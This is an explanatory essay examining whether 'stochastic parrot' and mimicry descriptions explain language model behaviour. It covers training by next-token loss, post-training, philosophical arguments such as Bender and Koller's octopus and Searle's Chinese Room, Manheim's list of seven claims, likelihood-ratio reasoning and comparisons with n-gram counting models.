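# Whether stochastic parrot or mimicry accounts can explain language model behaviour

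## How a language model is built and what it is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have such a model at their core. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. People have argued ever since over whether that description, or the looser charge that models merely mimic human writing, explains what these systems do. Much of the argument relies on the claim that a language model only ever predicts the next word. This claim is partly right, and the way developers build and train a model shows which part.

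### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. As Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". The splits need not match units of meaning, which explains much of why such models struggled with long sums.

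Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next, written p(next token | preceding tokens), where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". If only four tokens could follow it, the model might give "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program samples from these probabilities, which means it picks a token at random but picks "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33% of the time, and so on. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the phrase and runs the model again, which might now give "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. A chatbot writes all its text by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

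Training uses the same numbers. Developers take existing text, let the model assign probabilities to the next token, and look at how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Over a whole passage the penalties add up:

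loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

So the two tokens "all the" have a total loss of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08, which is the negative logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77, the probability of getting both in a row. Training uses calculus to find which way to nudge each of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to make the loss a little smaller. The parameters start out random, and after billions of such nudges the predictions become very good. This stage is called pretraining. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

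A table of word counts could predict the next word only for short and common phrases. For *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) searched Google for the words "tickled an echidna" and found no page that contained them. Such a table has no counts for what follows a phrase that nobody has written, so a good predictor needs something more general, though the formula for the loss does not specify what.

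Williamson, a mathematician, compares two guessing tasks. In the first, a word is missing from a passage about a monkey that opens a 1909 algebra book. Anybody can make a few reasonable guesses, but nobody can be sure. In the second, a symbol is missing from a proof in a graduate geometry textbook. A reader who can't follow the proof will guess that the symbol stands for some point, while a reader who can follow it knows almost for certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system very good at prediction must have some sort of understanding. That goes a bit further than the example supports, since a model might have memorised a famous textbook. But the example shows that there is no obvious limit to the amount of knowledge that can be useful for prediction.

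To turn the input text into output probabilities, the network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers, called the model's internal activations, differ with every text, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained and given no further training. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper describes installing one, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on a laptop and typing "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence without naming anyone, adding made-up claims that this president was the first ever to resign under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter,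 GPT-2 continued that too, with a rambling passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. In ordinary text, the words "who was the president in 1880" are more likely to appear in the middle of a sentence than just before an answer.

This is partly because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as Piper admits. A base model can also answer questions if the text it is given looks like the kind that contains answers. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a line that begins "Q:", asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". The most likely next word is "Charles", followed by "Darwin", because the training text is full of question-and-answer lists. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a chatbot that works this way. A hidden preamble introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample exchanges, which make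 a helpful reply the likely continuation. The base model therefore already has much of the knowledge needed to answer questions, but it doesn't consistently treat a question as a request.

That contrast is now less clear, because recent base models are no longer trained only on what people happened to write on the internet. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a modern model's training. The base model first trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar material, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in that second batch.

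### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually has three steps, and the mimicry question looks different at each.

In instruction tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them. According to the summary of a typical recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the loss is still next-token loss, so the model is still learning to predict existing text. In the early days, people wrote that text. Hired labellers supplied the demonstrations for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. More recently, Ettinger and colleagues trained their larger reasoning model on about 2.25 million examples, and other language models wrote most of the responses. The resulting model mostly imitates the output of other models, which learned from human text either directly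 or through further models.

The second step is reinforcement learning from ratings. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to reproduce the rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its own responses score higher. The target is now a score that stands in for human approval, not a text to match. The InstructGPT team also penalised the model, token by token, for drifting away from its instruction-tuned version, so imitation still had some influence. A popular shortcut skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

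Ettinger and colleagues gave their model further demonstrations to imitate, using reasoning written by another model, Qwen3 32B, and its performance got worse. They read this as a sign that learning from imitation was close to saturation. They then paired the same kind of text with even poorer responses and trained the model to prefer the better of the two. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7, so the model could still learn from comparisons using this kind of text after imitating it had stopped helping.

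The third step is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests. The clearest case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model and skipped the demonstrations. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and the required layout. The reward did not compare the model's steps with human writing, so existing human text was not the target. Human text was still the starting point, because the base model supplied the first attempts and the reward can only strengthen something the model already produces now and then. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists what DeepSeek added for its main release, R1, including examples of worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning and a later round aimed at human preferences.

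### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called written reasoning or chain of thought. They generate these steps one token at a time, just as they generate the answer. Because each token is added to the input for the next, the model can use a partial result it wrote earlier when generating later tokens, much as a person uses scratch paper.

In 2022, people got models to show step-by-step working by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and Shanahan could fairly describe the result as pattern completion that mimicked well-formed arguments in the prompt or the training text. Reinforcement learning complicates that description. As R1-Zero trained, its responses grew longer and its accuracy rose, though no one had shown it longer solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model also began to go back over what it had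 written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". It surely picked up these words from human writing, where "wait" is common, but the reward influenced when it uses them and what it writes next.

### "Just predicts the next word"

Piper's column argued that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because of all the training that follows the first stage. A reader replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the output, since after all three steps of post-training the model still produces a list of probabilities, and a program still picks one token and repeats the process. Shanahan called this an engineering fact, and added that training on ratings leaves a model of human language that is only slightly skewed, as if developers had supplemented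 the original corpus with a lot of text that raters liked.

The argument works well for ratings but less well for checkable answers, where the extra "corpus" would have to consist of solutions the model itself produced during training. The word "predict" also means something different after reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the 0.44 for "all" is a forecast about a body of text, and one could check it against that text. Once the model has been through reinforcement learning, the same number is a tendency to write "all", which depends partly on what earned reward, and there need not be any document that it forecasts.

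Piper also argues that a model can produce deliberately *unlikely* text on request. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a surprising sentence is what one would expect to come next after a user has asked for one.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a more careful case in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it as one. In the same way, further training to answer questions gives a language model a new function. They also imagine two models, one trained on baseball and the other on baking. Both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the first handles questions about pitchers well and questions about eggs badly. A defender of "just prediction" could reply that the difference lies in the training text, and that this is a statistical explanation.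 That is true, but once the training text is used to explain the difference, adding that the model "predicts the next token" explains very little more.

The phrase "next-token prediction" describes the format of a model's output, but not how the model computes it. Millière and Buckner recall Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies to anything one might say. Blockhead and a machine that works out every reply afresh could print the same tokens in the same order, so printing one token at a time doesn't show which kind of machine is at work. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for arguing from the format that a system lacks some ability, as if a piano could not produce harmony because all it does is strike strings with hammers.

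Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic examined the way Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found positions laid out inside the network along helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, which the network compares by rotating them. Training on prediction produced that mechanism, but nobody could have inferred it from the phrase "next-token prediction". The result shows only that the training task doesn't specify the method the network will use. It is not enough to establish Alexander's further suggestion that the processing looks like normal thinking at a higher level.

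A model that writes one token at a time can still take into account more than the next token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that training on the next token alone can produce a model whose longer passages no test of limited complexity can distinguish from real ones. The proof covers an older type of network than the one in today's models. The result also does not support critics of the mimicry account, since an excellent mimic would produce passages that nobody can distinguish from the training text.

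Shanahan has since rejected the stronger reading of the 2022 paper. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives the word "just" no metaphysical significance and describes tasks as able to be "cast as" next-token prediction, replacing the earlier paper's "reduced to".

If the output format can't settle the matter, the evidence has to come from what models do and what goes on inside them. The dispute is mostly about three kinds of behaviour. The first is sustained work on conceptual problems that have no answer key. For example, when a user asks what makes a statement a lie, the model proposes a definition, considers remarks that are true but misleading, and reworks the definition over many steps. The second is self-correction, as when a model halfway through some algebra writes "wait", goes back to a minus sign it had dropped, and arrives at a different answer. The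 third is constraint-sensitive refusal, in which a model helps someone get back into their own email account but declines an almost identically worded request about a former partner's account.

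## What the stochastic parrot and mimicry descriptions claim

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the energy that large models consume, the prejudices in text taken from the web, and datasets too big to document. The phrase appears in a short passage about why readers find a model's output meaningful. People have since used it for a range of related claims, and evidence can test only some of them.

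### The 2021 passage

The passage begins with how people talk to each other. Speakers share background knowledge and know that they share it, and they keep track of what the other person is thinking as they try to get something across. A reader interprets a stranger's text in much the same way, by building up a partial picture of the author. Bender and colleagues argue that a model produces text without any wish to communicate and without any picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking. They reason that its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that a machine can't do so anyway. In their view, any coherence the text seems to have comes from the reader.

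"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training, guided by probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". A linguistic form is the part of language that one can see or hear, such as the letters of the word "coconut", as opposed to the fruit.

The "stitching together" claim is hard to test until someone specifies how long the pieces are. A search of the training text could disprove the claim if the pieces are whole sentences, but if they are single words, it is true of nearly every sentence anyone has written. "Haphazardly" describes the last step, in which a program picks a token at random, better than it describes the computation that gave "all" a probability of 0.44. The claim that there is no model of the world is easier to test, because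 researchers can look for one inside a network.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues consider systems that steer a model toward certain topics or styles, and deny that steering amounts to communicative intent. They write that one clear way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. By that test, a company could change whether its chatbot has communicative intent by signing a contract that made the company liable for the chatbot's statements, without changing the model. Accountability matters a great deal for other reasons, but nobody could detect it by studying the model.

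Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence and is sympathetic to it. Salvaggio finds the point about training data easy to rebut, because much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, but answers that the data preserve only the surface of that sharing and not the intent behind it: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Salvaggio has more trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, since an industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader. This makes the passage harder to apply to current assistants, because post-training on human ratings gives a model information about readers that the models of 2021 did not have.

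### Form, meaning and the octopus

The theory behind the passage comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), an earlier paper on natural language understanding (NLU) by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. According to Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), the dispute started with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), written M ⊆ E × I. Understanding is the process of working out i from e. Intents concern something outside language. Somebody who says "Open the window" wants an actual window opened, and a listener who understands the words recognises that intent. They argue that a language model can't learn meaning because it trains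 only on expressions, and nobody can learn how two things are related from examples of only one of them.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, it sends the kind of praise B used to send, which satisfies A. Then an angry bear attacks A, who begs for advice on how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of this message, it replied,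 "You're not going to get away with this!"

The definition of understanding is the least testable part of the argument. Philosophers who locate meaning in the use of words, or in the inferences that words support, would reject it, and no experiment will change their minds. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, separates syntax from semantics as Bender and Koller do. Rapaport counts every relation among a system's own words and symbols as syntax, however rich, and reserves "semantics" for relations between the system and the world. By these definitions, a model trained on text alone has no semantics. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it leaves open what such a model can do.

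The claim that models train only on form was fair in 2021 but is much less so now. Many current models also train on images, and a model trained on thousands of labelled photographs of coconuts can pick one out of a row of fruit. Reinforcement learning on programs connects code to what happens when a computer runs it. Bender and Koller allowed for this, writing that a system could conceivably learn some meaning if its data contained more than form. So their argument applies only in part, or not at all, to most of the assistants that people call parrots today.

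The remaining step, from "trained on form" to "no access to meaning", conflates two abilities the octopus might lack, connecting words to objects and working out how those objects relate to each other. Suppose that A and B often mention how long it takes to walk from the beach to the spring and from the spring to the cave. From enough of these messages, the octopus could work out an accurate map of the island. If put ashore, it still wouldn't know which of the things in front of it was the beach. But it could tell A that the cave is closer than the spring, which is what A needs to know when running from a bear. The story shows at most that the octopus can't connect words to objects. It may still be able to work out how the objects relate to each other, and giving good advice mostly depends on that.

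Michael, whom Rapaport quotes, points out that predicting the next word is different from predicting what is true. "Pigs fly" may well appear more often than "pigs walk", so facts can't be read directly from word counts. But a good predictor also has to do well on a farming manual and on a child's question about pigs, where "fly" would be a poor guess. To tell these contexts apart, it needs some of the information that the raw counts obscure.

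Bender and Koller also predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Current models can, and they give sensible advice about bears too. A defender can fairly answer that the web has plenty of text about arithmetic and bear safety, while the octopus had only the conversations of two people. The coconut catapult is then the more relevant example, because nobody had written about it before, and the argument implies that models will fail on things that are new in this way. Experiments on invented languages test a prediction of this kind.

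### What Bender and Mitchell say now

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", returned to the phrase in a March 2026 blog post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". She says the phrase describes language models but not the larger AI systems that contain them, and she locates the parroting in next-token training. She adds that nobody designed language models to play back text verbatim. A model repeats smaller spans of text when they are a probable continuation of what came before. The phrase is also meant to stop people from concluding that a model is intelligent because it sounds human.

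That warning is a good one, because we would expect any system trained on enough prose to write fluently, whatever else it can or can't do. But the warning only concerns weak evidence such as fluency, and leaves open what stronger evidence might show.

Bender went further in a May 2026 post, calling the phrase a description rather than an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Bender also pointed out that "stochastic" already allows for remixing, so a model's ability to produce new sentences doesn't count against the description. Bender accepted that models trained on both images and text may understand in a thin sense. This follows from the 2020 definition, because such models have learned some connections between words and things other than words.

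The first of these statements doesn't fit the 2021 paper well. The phrase may be a description, but the sentences before it argue for a conclusion. Earlier in the paper, Bender and colleagues wrote that no language understanding takes place when models do well on comprehension tests, and that careful manipulation of the test data can show this. They were referring to experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. If doing worse without those clues is evidence that a model doesn't understand, then doing equally well without them should be some evidence that it does.

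Bender's other recent statements agree with the May post. Gwendolyn Rak interviewed Bender for IEEE Spectrum in June 2026. According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender said that the phrase describes language models that generate synthetic text, and that it was never an insult or a label for all AI. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender summarised the 2020 argument as the claim that language models manipulate only form and imitate the way people use language. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), Bender described Anthropic's work with the philosopher Amanda Askell on Claude's character as interactive fiction in which the machine remixes text.

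Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, suggest that nothing a model did could count against this view, since in their view even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about colleagues who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding. His rule is more open-minded because it removes the flattering label but still allows for evidence about what the loop does.

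If "without reference to meaning" is true of a text-only model by definition, it applies equally to a model that fails at algebra and one that succeeds, so it can't explain either result.

### Seven claims under one phrase

In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal writes that the researcher David Manheim grew tired of people repeating "stochastic parrot" without saying what the argument was. In March 2026, Manheim published a list of seven claims that the phrase can stand for. The table gives each claim with its predictions, some of which are Manheim's and some inferred from the claim.

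| Claim | What it asserts | What it predicts | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics of which tokens come after which | Failure after any phrase too rare to have statistics | Sensible text after new phrases; internal states that represent more than recent tokens |
| Unreasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Nothing until someone names the operation, then its absence from the network | Finding the operation |
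| Optimization-artifact | Training produces surface patterns that look like competence | Collapse on problems unlike the training data | Steady performance on such problems |
| Frozen-knowledge | A model with fixed parameters can't revise its beliefs | Old answers persist despite new evidence | Revised answers, unless the critic requires changed parameters |
| Social-normative | Reasoning requires someone who can answer for what they assert | Nothing about performance | Only a change in how people treat models |
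| Teleological | Reasoning requires goals, which a model lacks | No pursuit of an outcome by new means when the old ones fail | Such pursuit, unless the critic denies that the goals are genuine |
| Spiritual | Reasoning requires consciousness, a soul or something else that computation can't supply | Nothing | Nothing |

Manheim considers the claim that language models are Markov chains no longer tenable. A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the present state, and the language models of twenty years ago were Markov chains whose state was the last few words. A modern model is one too, if its state is taken to be all the text it can read at once. But there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible sequences of a thousand tokens from a list of 50,000, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could count how often each sequence occurs or store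 the results. Calling a modern model a Markov chain is therefore technically true but uninformative, and it is false if it means what people usually have in mind, that the model is a big table of word statistics.

One reader objected that the 2021 paper never made the Markovian claim. This seems right, since Bender and colleagues explain that older models looked at about five words or fewer and that newer networks take in far more text. The reader attributed a weaker claim to them, that a model with only pretraining does nothing but predict tokens from their context, and considered it correct but out of date for models with post-training. The weaker claim is correct about the training task, but it doesn't specify how the network makes its predictions.

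The optimization-artifact claim is the easiest to refute, because it predicts when models should fail. Manheim thinks it has been seriously weakened, citing expert-level performance in mathematics and signs that networks represent the things they reason about. Taken to an extreme, the claim would also apply to people, because evolution is an optimization process and it produced their brains. A defender then has to explain which kinds of optimization can produce real competence and why training isn't one of them.

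The psychologist Gary Marcus has made the unreasoning claim specific. He holds that reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules that operate on variables. He grants that networks have rich internal representations but argues that they are the wrong kind. He therefore expects models to fail on problems that require applying a rule to unfamiliar cases, and he once gave about a 90% chance that current approaches would not scale to general intelligence. Recent progress has weakened some of the examples he relied on. Critics who insist only that models don't do *real* reasoning, and won't say which operation is missing, are making something close to the spiritual claim.

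Manheim's opponents can retreat in a similar way on the frozen-knowledge claim. If a user tells a model that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model will plan around Thursday for the rest of the conversation, even though its parameters don't change. Opponents can reply that this only simulates a change of belief. Bender and colleagues' paper mentions few-shot learning, the standard name for learning from the prompt, though it describes the technique as retraining on very small datasets. Manheim is therefore wrong to suggest that they could not have known about it.

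Manheim calls the social-normative claim "caged". If being answerable to others is part of what reasoning is, then a model that never made an error would still not reason, and engineers could not change that. The same reader distinguished two versions of the claim. The first is a theory about the world, that only speakers who share a social life can master a language, and the performance of language models is evidence against it. The second is a rule for using the word "language", and no performance could be evidence against that. The reader thinks sceptics have increasingly moved from theories like the first to rules like the second as models kept doing things the sceptics hadn't expected.

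The list leaves out grounding, the claim that understanding requires a connection to things outside the text, which the catapult and bear examples are meant to illustrate. Some people say this connection comes through a body or senses. A more demanding version from the same discussion is that nobody can learn about cause and effect from fixed data, because learning it requires intervening and seeing what happens. These versions lead to different predictions. If senses are what matters, models trained on images should describe what things look like better than text-only models do. Pictures won't help much if intervention is what matters, but a model that writes programs, runs them and observes when they crash should learn something it couldn't get from reading code.

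Manheim borrows the term "conflationary alliance" for people relying on such different claims under one name. Someone who thinks models are crude and someone who thinks nobody takes responsibility for them can both agree that models are parrots without noticing that they mean different things. Salvaggio makes the second kind of claim, reading the phrase as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". A model's ability to prove theorems would not make that description less accurate.

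### Whether behaviour can separate imitation from understanding

Several of these claims assume that a system could act exactly as if it understood and still not understand. The best-known defence of this assumption is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches their shapes, uses the rulebook to find which shapes to write in reply, and passes his answers back. The people outside think a native speaker wrote them, but the man doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running a program, which amounts to following rules for handling shapes, is never enough for understanding.

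A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding would belong to the whole. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and still not know a word of Chinese. Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras, to connect the symbols to the world. Searle objects that the cameras only send in more symbols. Salvaggio makes the same argument about a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left, since the model receives the state of the train as more text. But the chatbot's answer now changes when the train departs, which is some connection to the world. Anyone who says this is the wrong kind of connection needs to specify what kind would be right.

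People often mention the Chinese Room and the octopus together, but only the octopus argument predicts how a system will behave. The octopus fails when the bear arrives, whereas Searle stipulates that the man in the room answers perfectly. Better models can therefore count as evidence against the octopus argument, but not against the Chinese Room.

Rapaport sets out the conflict as three statements that can't all be true: anything that passes the Turing Test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are stochastic parrots that don't think. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Searle would reject the first statement. Rapaport also questions how much we can conclude from calling a model a parrot. At the lowest level, a model stitches forms together and a brain fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that meaning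 comes out of the firing of neurons. The comparison shows that a description of the lowest level can't by itself rule out meaning. It doesn't show that stitching forms together produces meaning, and Rapaport doesn't think it shows this.

Blockhead, Block's machine with a stored reply for everything, is the clearest example of intelligent-seeming behaviour without intelligence. Block meant it to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, which is hard to dispute as a point of logic. The example has much less force against actual models, because the table would need an entry for every possible conversation, and the earlier Markov chain calculation shows how large that number is. Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, and a system that small can handle an open-ended range of questions only by working out most of its answers. Behaviour can therefore rule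 out a table if the questions are varied enough and their answers weren't in the training text, but it is weaker evidence of how the system works the answers out.

A more practical problem is that training on human text makes the usual signs of understanding less reliable. Among people, saying "I see what you mean" or admitting to a mistake is a fair sign of understanding. A model trained on billions of sentences by people who understood what they were saying will produce the same signs whether or not it understands anything. Similarly, a doctor can't learn much from the symptoms reported by a patient who has memorised the textbook, but can still learn from a blood test. The equivalent of the blood test for a language model is a task it can't get right just by sounding like someone who understands.

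### Comparing predictions

This can be put more exactly. Let E be something a model does. The question is how probable E is if the mimicry account is true, compared with how probable it is if some rival account is true:

P(E | mimicry) / P(E | rival)

This is a likelihood ratio. E supports mimicry if the ratio is above 1, supports the rival if it is below 1, and is not evidence for either if it equals 1. Multiplying the odds of mimicry over the rival before seeing E by this ratio gives the updated odds.

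Suppose a researcher invents a card game, writes down the rules, and asks a model which of five moves is legal. On the mimicry account, the model picks whichever move sounds most like a move in a card game, without applying these particular rules. If all five sound equally plausible, it should be right 20% of the time. On a rival account, the model applies the rules with occasional slips and is right 80% of the time. A correct answer is therefore four times as likely on the rival account, so somebody who began at 4 to 1 in favour of mimicry should now think the two accounts equally likely. After three correct answers, the odds are 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance that the mimicry account is right. This assumes that the three questions are separate tests. If the same trick would solve all of them, three correct answers are little more evidence than one.

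A wrong answer would favour mimicry. Its ratio is 0.8/0.2, so a single mistake would multiply the odds of mimicry relative to its rival by four. If the model says it has understood the rules perfectly, which it might do 95% of the time on either account, the ratio is 1 and the remark favours neither. This is why Mitchell's warning about fluent language is correct.

A defender of mimicry could explain the three correct answers by saying that the training text contains many examples of people applying written rules to particular cases, and that the model was imitating those. This may well be true, but a model that imitates the application of rules closely enough to find the legal move has applied the rules, just as children who learn long division by imitating a teacher are still dividing. The revised mimicry account gives a correct answer the same 80% probability as the rival account does.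 The ratio is 1 because the two accounts now predict the same behaviour.

The problem gets worse if the defender explains a wrong answer by saying that the model was imitating a careless player. Human text contains both good and bad reasoning, and examples of people following and breaking rules, so almost anything a model does could be imitating some pattern in it. An account that permits imitation of any pattern, at any level, is compatible with every outcome, but it can't make every outcome likely, because the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer must add up to 1. If the defender gives each of them 50%, three correct answers have a probability of 0.125, while the rival account gives them 0.512, about four times as much. If the defender gives no probabilities, there is no prediction to test, and the account can only be fitted to the result afterwards.

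Attributing every success to understanding and every failure to a slip explains just as little. In the card game, the rival account did well only because it included a numerical estimate of how often the model would slip.

Some mimicry accounts make specific predictions. According to one, a model reproduces strings from its training text, perhaps with a few words changed. According to the surface-statistics account, a model can produce new strings, but these depend only on which tokens tend to occur near each other. The model should therefore do poorly whenever the usual associations point to the wrong answer. Another account is that the model imitates speakers, so its behaviour should vary with the kind of person the text suggests. The first account is the easiest to check, since this requires only a model's output and a way to search its training text.

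## How much of the output is copying or recombination

For decades, engineers built language models that stitched together word sequences from their training text, based on how often each one occurred. Researchers can compare today's models with these older ones, search a model's output for copied passages, or give the model tasks in which familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer.

### Predicting by counting

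An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using only counts from some body of text:

P(next token | last n − 1 tokens) = count(last n − 1 tokens, then this token) / count(last n − 1 tokens)

If "and thanks for" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "and thanks for all" occurs 440 times, a 4-gram model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word. The surface-statistics account fully describes this model, which contains only counts of which tokens follow which.

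Longer contexts give better predictions, but many contexts far shorter than the thousand-token sequences considered earlier never occur in the training data. A list of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, while a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible strings are gibberish. If only five tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 10¹⁴ sensible strings of 20 tokens, only about six times as many as the training set could hold. But there would be about 10²⁸ sensible strings of 40 tokens, and most paragraphs are longer than that. When a context has never occurred, the formula gives 0/0. The usual remedy is backoff, which means dropping the earliest token and trying again with the shorter context.

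*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to phrases of any length. A table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, so the paper instead uses a sorted index that can be searched in a fraction of a second. Its model predicts the next token from the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the index. On human-written documents it hadn't seen, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched, the figure rose above 75%.

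They then ran the same test on text generated by language models, including Llama 2. If models relied on stock phrases more than people do, the counts should have predicted the models' text better. Overall, the counts predicted both about equally well. However, when the program always chose the model's most probable token instead of sampling, the resulting text matched longer stretches of the index than human writing does. With ordinary sampling, Llama 2 by this measure relied on stock phrases no more than the people who wrote the test documents.

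The counts also contained information that the models lacked. GPT-J, an older open model, was trained on the same text that Liu and colleagues indexed, yet mixing the counts into its predictions closed 12% of the gap between its score and a perfect one. If GPT-J had been a compressed copy of the counts, adding them should have made little difference.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) reports the figures that seem to support the surface-statistics account most strongly. Nguyen trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared its predictions with 378 counting rules. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and may ignore some of them or let any token take their place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, while another counts what follows "the", any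 word, and then "dog". For 79% of the model's predictions, the closest rule gave the highest probability to the same next token as the model. For a larger model on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

However, Nguyen's procedure picked the closest rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. Choosing among 378 rules in hindsight can make them look more predictive than they are. When Nguyen used a single backoff rule throughout, agreement on TinyStories dropped to 56.7%. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions and not an explanation, because they don't determine which rule will fit the next prediction. Nguyen also thinks that leading models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

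Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoid this problem by using the same three measures for every word: how common it is, its 5-gram probability, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it. They examined over 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The fit peaked early in training, when the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. It then dropped sharply, most in the largest models, but never below half.

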